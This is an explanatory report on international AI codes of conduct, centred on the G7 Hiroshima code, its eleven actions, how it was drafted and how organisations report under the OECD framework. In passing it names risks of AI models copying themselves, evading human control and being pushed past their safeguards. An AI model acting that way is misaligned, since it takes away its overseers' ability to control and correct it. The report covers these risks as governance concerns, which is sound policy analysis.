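# Industry safety commitments and the prospects for an international code of conduct for advanced AI

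## What is an international code of conduct for AI?

An international code of conduct for AI is a written set of actions that governments expect of AI developers, or of one another, and that is not legally binding in itself. The best known is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Hiroshima code), which the G7, a group of seven industrial democracies, published on 30 October 2023. It offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of "advanced AI systems", according to the text reproduced in *Documents of Achievement* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The code uses that term for the most capable AI, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative systems, which produce text, images or software. Later texts more often use "frontier model",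 meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

AI companies have since made joint safety promises, and governments have put forward several more texts. But there is still no code that all the main AI powers, above all the United States and China, have adopted. Whether these promises and texts could become one depends a good deal on what kind of instrument a code is.

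### Codes, treaties, laws, standards and promises

Lawyers class codes of conduct as soft law, meaning international texts that state expectations without creating legal duties. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, also includes principles and declarations. Writers on technology policy often use "soft law" more broadly. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* applies it to any programme whose expectations a government cannot directly enforce, so a company's internal AI principles also count.

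Very little of the soft law on AI consists of codes of conduct. *Soft law 2.0*, a study by researchers at Arizona State University, counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019. About 79% were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 23 were codes of conduct or professional guidelines. A principle names a value, such as transparency, while a code specifies an action that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report with each major release.

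A treaty, by contrast, creates legal duties for the states that join it. Only states can be parties, so a treaty usually applies to companies through the national laws that implement it. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Multilateral treaties typically take decades to negotiate, according to Guruparan, while developers now replace their leading models every few months.

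National law binds everyone within a country's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it. For example, TRT World's *G7 aim to adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation* recounts that in spring 2023 Italy took OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT offline for some weeks while investigating a possible breach of personal data rules.

A technical standard is a detailed specification, agreed in a standards body, that people can use to check a product or process. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, the first international standard for AI management systems (an organisation's procedures for governing its own AI). Following a standard is normally optional, but a law or a purchasing contract can make it compulsory. Standards can also supply detail that a code leaves out. For example, if a code tells developers to test for dangerous capabilities,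 a standard can specify the test.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though President Trump called it morally binding. The main difference from a code is that companies choose what to promise, whereas a code written by governments can include provisions that no company has accepted. In practice the distinction is less clear, because Trump signed the accord alongside the executives, and companies can endorse a code that governments wrote.

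Guruparan notes that soft law can turn into hard law if its principles become widely accepted and states visibly treat them as legal obligations.

### Four questions to ask of any such text

Governments and companies have called their texts codes, accords, calls, commitments and declarations, but these titles are a poor guide to what anyone has to do. The answers to four questions are more informative.

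1. Whom does it address? The Hiroshima code is for organisations that develop advanced AI, and universities and public bodies may endorse it as well as companies. Other texts divide the work. The demands in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders and ministers of 20 countries signed, fall partly on companies, partly on governments and partly on UN member states. If a text addresses everybody at once, it is hard to say afterwards who failed.

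2. What does it require? An outsider can check whether a developer ran a named test before release. It is much harder to check whether the developer took "appropriate measures". Strong wording does not settle the matter either: the Call for Control includes "mandatory" pre-deployment testing, but a call of this kind has no power to make testing mandatory.

3. Who checks? *Soft law 2.0* separates internal mechanisms, which run on an organisation's own resources (staff training, say, or a responsible committee), from external ones, in which independent third parties oversee the programme. A company may assess itself quite honestly, but readers of the assessment have no way of knowing that it did.

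4. What follows a breach? Under a law the answer may be a fine or a ban. Under a code it has to come from somewhere else: damage to reputation, loss of insurance or funding that depends on compliance, or the arrival of the stricter law that the company hoped to avoid. *Soft law 2.0* treats such incentives as essential, because without them a programme may never get past publication.

The table gives the usual answers for each kind of instrument. There are exceptions to most of them.

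| Instrument | Whom it addresses | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that join | Legal duties, often broad | Other parties, sometimes an inspectorate | Diplomatic or legal action between states |
| National law | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Legal duties, often detailed | Regulators and courts | Fines, bans, lawsuits |
| Technical standard | Whoever adopts it | A detailed specification | Auditors or certifiers | Loss of the certificate |
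| International code | The companies or states it names | Expected actions, mostly in general terms | Often nobody; sometimes readers of self-reports | Criticism, or pressure for a law |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies that sign | What the signers chose | The company, or an auditor it hires | Loss of reputation |

### The bodies involved

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy, and the European Union also takes part. It has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). One member presides each year, hosts the summit and supplies the staff. The G7 therefore cannot bind its members, and work begun under one presidency depends on the next to continue it. The presidency passes from France to the United States in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations'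 *What Does the G7 Do?* puts the members' share of the world's economic output at about 45%, but China is not a member. The presiding country can invite guests, including people from outside government. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI attended a lunch with leaders at the June 2026 summit in Évian, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*.

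The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a permanent staff, which the G7 lacks. It has 38 member countries and supplies the G7 with data, analysis and standards, according to its page *Members and partners*. China, India and Brazil take part in its work as partners but are not members. In 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G7 built the Hiroshima code on these principles. The OECD also runs the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire through which organisations publish how they apply the code.

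Nearly every state, including China, belongs to the United Nations. Its General Assembly can only make recommendations. Its Security Council can pass resolutions that bind states, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

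A series of AI summits runs alongside these organisations. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China attended. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have no charter, and each host sets its own agenda. Governments and companies have used them to issue declarations and make promises.

AI safety institutes, such as the British one now called the AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI. They matter to any code of conduct because few other public bodies have the staff or the access to models to check what developers report. Several countries' institutes formed a network, which first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories of the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration by six governments,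 ten companies and several civil society groups, want the network to help make test methods and results comparable between countries (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

### Why governments sought a common code

Companies build the most capable AI models in very few places. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Yet people use the models nearly everywhere. The Kenyan or Canadian government can regulate what firms at home do with an American model, but it has little influence over how the developer tested that model before release. Harm also crosses borders. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported in October 2026 that misuse of AI is one suspected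 cause of a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computer systems. The intruders and the developers of their tools could all be outside Japan.

The other reason is cost. When the G7's digital ministers met in Japan in April 2023, their governments were already taking different approaches to regulation. European lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, with legal obligations for developers. Italy had just let ChatGPT back online. Japan, as TRT World reported, wanted flexible governance and opposed "preemptive, catch-all regulation". A developer that sells in all of these markets has to learn each set of rules and perhaps repeat its tests and rewrite its documents for each market. A large company can afford this, but a small one may stay out of some countries. Developers could avoid much of this duplication if regulators accepted the same tests and reports.

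The Hiroshima code lets jurisdictions implement its actions in their own ways, so it can bring expectations closer together without producing a single set of rules.

The advantage of a code was speed. Bloomberg's *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up ‘Hiroshima Process’ to Govern AI* (2023) reported that in May 2023 the G7 leaders wanted results by the end of the year. They had a finished text in a little over five months. They presented it as a stopgap for organisations to follow while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

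Critics doubt that the lasting rules will follow. Guruparan warns that soft law lets states avoid legal obligations on important subjects, and that certain questions of international security need hard law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, welcomed the Hiroshima process but urged the G7 in 2025 to turn its principles into enforceable law (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*). Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer may cross.

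The strength of these objections probably depends on the action a code calls for. Most developers can publish a safety report at modest cost, and a code may be enough to get them to do it. It is less likely to get them to hold back a profitable model that failed a test, since a rival that ignores the code gains from every delay.

### Chronology, May 2023 to November 2026

- 19 May 2023: G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, agree to start the Hiroshima AI Process.
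- 30 October 2023: The G7 publishes the Hiroshima code.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park.
- 1 December 2023: G7 digital ministers agree the wider Hiroshima policy framework.
- May 2024: Japan launches the Friends Group, a circle of countries that support the process.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
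- November 2024: The network of AI safety institutes meets for the first time.
- 7 February 2025: The OECD opens the Reporting Framework.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 22 April 2025: The first organisations publish reports under the Framework.
- 22 September 2025: Campaigners launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit in New Delhi.
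- 16 March 2026: The Friends Group adopts an action plan.
- May 2026: G7 digital ministers meet in Paris.
- 17 June 2026: G7 leaders discuss AI with company heads at Évian.
- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council meets on AI.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord.
- 20 October 2026: G7 digital ministers agree to cooperate more closely on AI safety.
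- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies sign the Paris Call.

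## What does the Hiroshima code ask of AI developers?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is an eight-page document with a preamble and eleven actions, each with a one-sentence heading and some explanation. A careful developer would take many of these actions anyway, such as testing a system before release and guarding it against theft. It is harder to tell how much of each a developer must do before it can fairly claim to follow the code.

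### Drafting, May to October 2023

After the May summit, officials discussed the text in G7 working groups, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023). Over the summer the OECD compiled a report for them on the generative AI risks that most concerned members, including disinformation, privacy, intellectual property and security. On 7 September the G7 digital ministers (2023) called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They also published ten provisional principles, several of which resemble promises AI companies made at the White House in July.

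By mid-October the G7 had a fuller draft, the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), with an eleventh principle on training data. The public had little time to comment on it. The European Commission's consultation ran for one week, from 13 to 20 October (Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*). Three US agencies also asked for comments (Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation*, 2023). Japan's consultation ran from 24 October to 5 November (Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*), but the G7 published the final texts on 30 October, six days before it closed.

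Several provisions became softer between the draft and the final texts. The draft said organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "violate human rights", and the G7 dropped those words. It also replaced data "audits" with data "measures and protections", and added "where technically feasible" to the provision on marking AI-generated content. The draft called for safeguards on training data that could give a model harmful capabilities, but the code does not. A few provisions became stricter. For example, the final texts add evaluation reports to the information developers should share.

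The leaders published the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* alongside the code. The principles have nearly the same eleven headings, with less text under each. They apply, where relevant, to everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, while the code is for developers and adds practical detail, including a list of risks to test for. In December the ministers published the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which has a twelfth principle, on responsible use, that is not in the code.

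*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), the most detailed legal analysis of the code so far, sorts the code's 11 actions into three groups. Six concern risk management (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 11), two concern openness to outsiders (3 and 4), and three concern wider social aims (8 to 10).

### Actions 1 and 2: testing before and after release

Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should use both their own testers and independent outsiders, with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should test in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release. They should also keep records for tracing the data and decisions behind a system. These measures are meant to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable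 risks", a phrase the G7 did not define.

Action 1 also lists seven kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a system that makes it easier for people to design or acquire weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- risks to health and safety, including a system's capacity to control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
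- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- risks to individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction from a single event that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

The list is broad for 2023, but it leaves out loss of human control, except to the extent that self-copying implies it. That risk has since become a higher priority. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the chair's statement from a G7 ministers' meeting in October 2026 named unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

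Developers' commitments on these risks are fairly modest. They "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate" when designing their tests. A developer that briefly considered biological weapons and decided the risk did not apply would arguably have met this commitment. The provision on outside testers is firmer, since the text includes independent testing among the appropriate measures. But it does not specify how much access the testers should get or whether they may publish their findings.

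Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and take "appropriate action". The G7 encourages them to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards.

### Actions 3 and 4: public reports and shared warnings

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases" and keep it up to date. The report should cover, for example, safety evaluations, the system's capabilities and limits, its effects on society, and red-teaming results. Of the code's actions, this one is the closest to being checkable by outsiders, because anyone can see whether a report exists and covers those subjects.

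The quality of the report is harder to judge, because the standard, "meaningful information", is vague. The text also does not specify which releases are significant or whether the report should come out before the model does. Because action 3 is triggered by a release, it does not clearly call for a report if a developer uses a powerful model only inside the company.

Under Action 4, developers should "work towards" sharing information with one another, governments, researchers and civil society. This includes evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should also set up or join bodies that develop shared safety standards and tools. A warning from one company could help others, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well work on a competitor's.

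The Hiroshima code does not define an incident, specify who should receive reports or set a time limit for reporting. It asks developers to share information with public authorities only "as appropriate" and to protect intellectual property in their reporting. A company could use either provision to justify keeping a problem quiet.

### Actions 5 and 6: policies and security

Under action 5, developers should write risk management policies, publish their governance policies and train staff to follow them. Many large developers now have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A safety framework fits action 5 well, but a policy with no such tests or promises could fit too.

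Action 6 concerns security, especially of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Developers should therefore keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" and limit who has access. They should also assess cybersecurity risks, have a process for dealing with vulnerabilities, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The G7's standard for that programme is the protection that the company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

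The code does not specify which outside attackers a developer should prepare for, and defences that stop ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Action 6 also allows a developer to deliberately release an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), because its stated aim is to reduce "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access.

### Actions 7 to 11: labels, research, standards and data

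Under action 7, developers should give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible. One method is watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in the content.

Under Actions 8 and 9, developers should prioritise research that reduces risks and build systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education. An outsider could hardly ever show that a company had failed to do this, because almost any large developer can point to a medical project.

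Action 10 encourages developers to help write technical standards and to use them. Action 11 encourages them to manage the quality of training data and to respect privacy and copyright. It also restates their existing duty to comply with applicable laws.

### How the wording works

Most of the code's provisions use "should", and some use the weaker "encouraged". The strongest verb, "commit", applies to some of the vaguest tasks: giving attention to the listed risks, working with others to reduce them, and investing in research. More concrete tasks, such as publishing a report and storing weights securely, get only "should". The choice of verbs doesn't seem to follow a plan, so it is probably not a reliable guide to which actions matter most.

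The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) called on developers to commit to applying the code. Until a company does so, the code's sentences beginning "Organizations commit" describe a promise that the company has not made.

The code also contains qualifiers, mainly "as appropriate", "where appropriate" and "where feasible". Some flexibility is reasonable, because universities can endorse the code too, and a small laboratory cannot run the same tests as a large company. But the developer decides what is appropriate and does not have to explain the decision. The G7 could have asked developers to give reasons for leaving something out, which would have taken them little effort.

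Governments have even more freedom, because the preamble lets jurisdictions take their "own unique approaches" to implementation. The ministers' September statement had said these could be laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. It is therefore hard to see how a government could breach this clause. For example, the EU can make an action compulsory while Japan offers it as advice, and both will have implemented the code.

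The code lacks several things that a stricter text would contain. It sets no capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which extra duties begin. It doesn't even provide a test for what counts as an "advanced AI system". Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that it remains unclear whether the computing power used in training, the data or something else should decide this.

The code also sets no conditions for stopping development or deployment. The closest it comes is a sentence in the preamble saying that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but nobody has the job of deciding when a risk is substantial. The code does not include the "termination obligation" that CAIDP has urged the G7 to adopt for systems that evade human control.

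The code sets no deadlines, appoints no one to check compliance, and specifies no consequences for a breach. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools, and the resulting OECD Reporting Framework relies on developers' own accounts. In December 2023 the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the code, but the code has no procedure for removing an organisation from the list.

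### An example: releasing a model that can hack

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into a well-defended test network without human help. The developer has endorsed the code and wants to start selling access to the model in six weeks.

| Stage | What the code settles | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (action 1) | It should test for risks, with some independent testing, and give attention to hacking ability | Which tests to run, which outsiders to invite, and what result would be too dangerous |
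| Policies (action 5) | It should have a risk management policy and disclose how it governs AI | Whether the policy includes any condition for delaying a release |
| Security (action 6) | It should restrict access to the weights and watch for insider threats | Which attackers its defences should withstand |
| Release (action 3) | It should publish a report on the model | How much to reveal about the hacking tests, and when |
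| Misuse (action 2) | It should monitor for misuse and act on it | Whether to block a customer, restrict the model or withdraw it |
| Warnings (action 4) | It should work towards sharing what it learns | Whom to tell, and how soon |

A company cannot skip testing and still claim to follow the code. It can, however, find that its model is extremely good at breaking into networks and then sell it on schedule. The G7 allowed for this in the item on cyber risks, which says that such capabilities could be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". This is sensible, because the people who protect networks also need to find flaws, but the developer still has to work out how to help defenders without helping attackers. It could vet its customers, block certain requests, or give defenders access some months before everyone else. It could also decide that a warning in the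 terms of use is enough. A competitor with an identical model and test results might hold it back for a year, and both companies could say that they had followed the code.

Suppose intruders use the model to attack a hospital abroad, and the developer notices signs of this in its records. Under the code, the developer should document the incident and address the weakness. The "relevant public authorities" might be its own government, the hospital's government or both, and the code does not specify whether the developer should call them that day or mention the incident in its next annual report. In October 2026, G7 ministers were still discussing how to ensure rapid reporting of cyberattacks that involve advanced AI, according to Jiji Press.

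If the company had published the weights instead of selling access, it would be largely unable to carry out action 2. It could not see what people did with copies on their own machines or withdraw those copies.

### The case for a loose text

The obvious defence of leaving thresholds and penalties out of the code is that negotiating them would almost certainly have taken longer. In December 2023 G7 ministers said the finished texts showed that "democracies can act quickly".

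The need for agreement among the G7 members also limited what the code could contain. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the members' rules as of 2024. The EU, and so France, Germany and Italy, had a detailed AI law, and Canada was drafting one. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter rules for particular sectors. If the code had contained firm duties, some governments would have had to endorse obligations they did not want at home, and the EU might have had to accept a text weaker than its own law.

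Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably avoided a rigid definition of advanced AI so that the code would stay relevant as the technology changes. They add that a non-binding code can have practical effects, because companies can refer to it in contracts, courts may consider it when they decide who is liable for harm, and lawmakers can borrow from it.

These are good reasons for publishing a loose text in 2023, but weaker reasons for leaving it unchanged once the governments had more time.

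### The case against, and proposals for a second version

Habuka and Socol de la Osa find that the code overlaps a great deal with national rules in the G7, which they take as a sign that it could help connect those rules. But they conclude that its "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. The two findings may be related, because an instruction to take appropriate measures will overlap with almost any law on the subject.

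Vagueness also hinders one of the code's main purposes, sparing developers from repeating work in each market. Regulators in different countries can accept the same test only if they agree on what the test is. Companies' public reports are hard to compare if each company chose its own format.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa therefore propose a second version of the code, "HCOC 2.0". The simpler proposals are a glossary, a method for deciding which systems count as advanced, and standard formats for public reports and incident reports. They suggest that the public reports could follow a British government template that public bodies use to describe their algorithms. They would also sort systems into risk categories, perhaps borrowing from the EU's AI Act, and tie risk management to existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

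Other proposals go much further. High-risk systems could require certification, with assessments before and after release, and developers could face repeated audits under common procedures. People harmed by AI could get cheap, fast ways to resolve disputes, and governments could discuss making it easier for them to prove their case. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also suggest extending the code to companies that deploy AI and to users, and adding guidance on how governments use AI.

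The standard formats look like the best place to start, because they need no new law and would show fairly quickly which developers were leaving things out. Certification would be harder, because governments would have to agree on which certifiers to trust, and this would bring back the disagreements that the loose wording avoided. None of the proposals sets a capability level at which a developer should stop, although risk categories could be a step towards one.

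### Has the G7 revised the code?

The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to review and update it as necessary, but there is no sign that it has changed the text. The official documents page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications carries the 2023 version, and CAIDP's timeline of the process, which runs to March 2026, lists no revision.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) updated the questionnaire instead, launching version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework to cover newer technology such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The new version still follows the code's eleven actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Revising a questionnaire is much easier than reopening a text that heads of government have endorsed. A revision can bring new subjects into developers' reports, but it cannot add duties that are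 not in the code.

At the G7 digital ministers' meeting on 20 October 2026, Japan's minister said that the Hiroshima process should respond nimbly to new risks, but 春夏冬's account of the meeting mentions no plan to rewrite the code. The ministers discussed which "appropriate measures" developers could take to identify, evaluate and reduce risks at every stage, before and after release, which is almost exactly the wording of action 1 from three years earlier. Jiji Press reported that they also agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk. These could finally give developers and regulators a shared idea of what "appropriate" testing is.

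## Who reports under the Hiroshima code, and what do the reports show?

By late November 2026, organizations had submitted 60 reports under the Reporting Framework, the OECD's questionnaire on the code, according to the OECD's list. Of these, 25 used the first version and 35 the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported, as have a South Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not reported.

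### How an organisation reports

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the procedure works like this:

1. The organisation must be based in an eligible country.
2. It answers every question.
3. It attests that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.
4. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered everything and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers.
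5. The OECD publishes the report in full. It may also ask for supporting information that it does not publish.
6. If the organisation has committed to the code, the OECD lists it under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process).
7. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The OECD states in its disclaimer that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, and that a listing under the brand does not certify compliance with the code.

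It can remove an organisation from the brand page for reporting late, ignoring a request for more information, being based in an ineligible country, knowingly giving wrong information or acting in a way that was "not in line with its submission". Removal is the closest thing to a penalty in the Hiroshima process. But OECD staff don't check the answers, so someone else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, would have to find the discrepancy first.

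Fewer organisations can report than the G7's talk of a global framework suggests. To report, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China does not appear to meet any of these conditions, so companies based there probably cannot report. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies cannot report, or may not be able to.

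### The first round, 2024 to 2025

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor the code, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire with them and outside experts. It tested the draft from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The testers included AI developers, universities and firms that sell compliance and auditing services. Afterwards the OECD set out to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes and build an online form.

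The version that opened on 7 February 2025 had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- public reporting on advanced AI systems;
- governance and the handling of incidents;
- labelling AI-generated content;
- research on safety;
- benefits to society.

Organisations answered almost entirely in their own words, at any length. They could write about one model, the whole company or a mixture.

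The OECD published the first 19 reports that April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations that reported, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and about eight large Japanese technology and telecoms companies. Six more organisations reported by the end of the year, including Amazon in October.

### One question, two answers

In question 1a, the OECD asked organisations how they define or classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The code does not define unreasonable risks, so the OECD was in effect asking each company to supply its own definition.

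OpenAI gave long answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It wrote that it scores models for dangerous capabilities. If a model scores "High", OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If a model scores "Critical", OpenAI must have them before developing it further. OpenAI also sorts risks into those that are acceptable, those it must reduce, and those that are unacceptable and call for redesigning or dropping the plan. It lists eight areas of concern, including bias and help with biological attacks.

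This is much more specific than the code, which has no conditions for stopping development. But the answer does not define "High" capability or explain how OpenAI decides that safeguards are sufficient. Readers have to look in OpenAI's safety framework for both.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same day, answers the question in one sentence that refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

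In response to question 1c, on testing before release, OpenAI described its use of outside testers. It said that more than 100 of them, speaking 45 languages between them, had tried to break its GPT-4o model before launch, and that two independent groups, METR and Apollo, had tested its o1 model. It did not say what result would have stopped a release. Anthropic again named a section of its website. It answered only a few questions directly, such as the one on staff training.

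A short answer does not show that Anthropic discloses less. Its hub linked at the time to its safety framework and to a long document on its newest model, and a reader who followed those links may have learned more about its tests than OpenAI's answers revealed. But the linked pages can change. Most of the answers cite the part of the hub called *Voluntary Commitments*, and its current version discusses how the company complies with SB 53, a law that California adopted months after Anthropic filed its report. Anyone who follows the links now will not see what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025. OECD staff check that links work, but that check does not show whether the text has changed.

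Some other organizations reported little about building advanced AI. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems, according to Bogen and colleagues. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, mostly described how it advises clients.

### What the studies of the first round found

The OECD published its own study, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), in September 2025. It examined submissions from 20 organisations, theme by theme. A later OECD page gives the number of reports in the study as 25, which cannot be right, because only 20 of the 25 first-round reports were out when the study was published. The last of the others, from the Indian company Infosys, appeared on 29 December. The figure of 25 seems to be the total for the whole first round.

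The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings:

- Large technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had the more advanced methods of evaluation.
- Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.
- Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few used technical labels such as watermarks.
- Companies that serve consumers published documents about their models, while companies that sell to businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts.
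- Several organisations found that writing the report helped their legal, technical and executive staff to work together.

An earlier article on the first 19 reports, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, adds that openness about training data was inconsistent.

The OECD relied on what companies wrote, so it counted a threshold whenever a company claimed to have one. The sample also includes only organisations that chose to report, which probably makes the industry look more careful than it is. The study is still useful as a catalogue of practices. For instance, it shows that several of the companies that most needed capability thresholds were already using them, although the G7 had left them out of the code.

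Bogen and colleagues, from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were more critical. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample is not representative. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, though the results are not especially flattering to large companies.

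The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models. About a third relied heavily on links. Companies described their testing but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. The questionnaire was partly at fault, because many questions took the form "does your organisation do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how it did X.

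Some of the largest developers gave the least detail, though they had the most staff to write answers and faced the most public scrutiny. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such companies prefer to manage their disclosures through their own documents.

Reporting organizations told the OECD that they strongly objected to anyone ranking the reports. They argued that a ranking could punish companies for honesty and discourage others from taking part. This worry is fair, because a company that admits to a weakness will look worse than one that keeps quiet. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a careful company gains very little from reporting if readers cannot tell a strong report from a weak one. Reputation is almost the only reward the Framework offers. Publishing comparable facts, such as how many days outside testers had with a model, would partly address both problems, since readers could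 draw their own conclusions without an official score.

### What version 2.0 changed

In December 2025 G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP's timeline. Version 2.0 of the reporting framework followed on 28 May 2026. It keeps the seven sections but changes some questions and replaces free text with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems others have built) now focus on the questions relevant to their role. The OECD (2026) says organisations can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

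The OECD wanted more small firms to take part. According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the changes were meant for companies with fewer resources. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reported that the aim was to extend the Framework "beyond large model developers".

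Participation grew. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Nine of the 31 came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had no reporters in the first round. Seven came from Japan and six from the United States.

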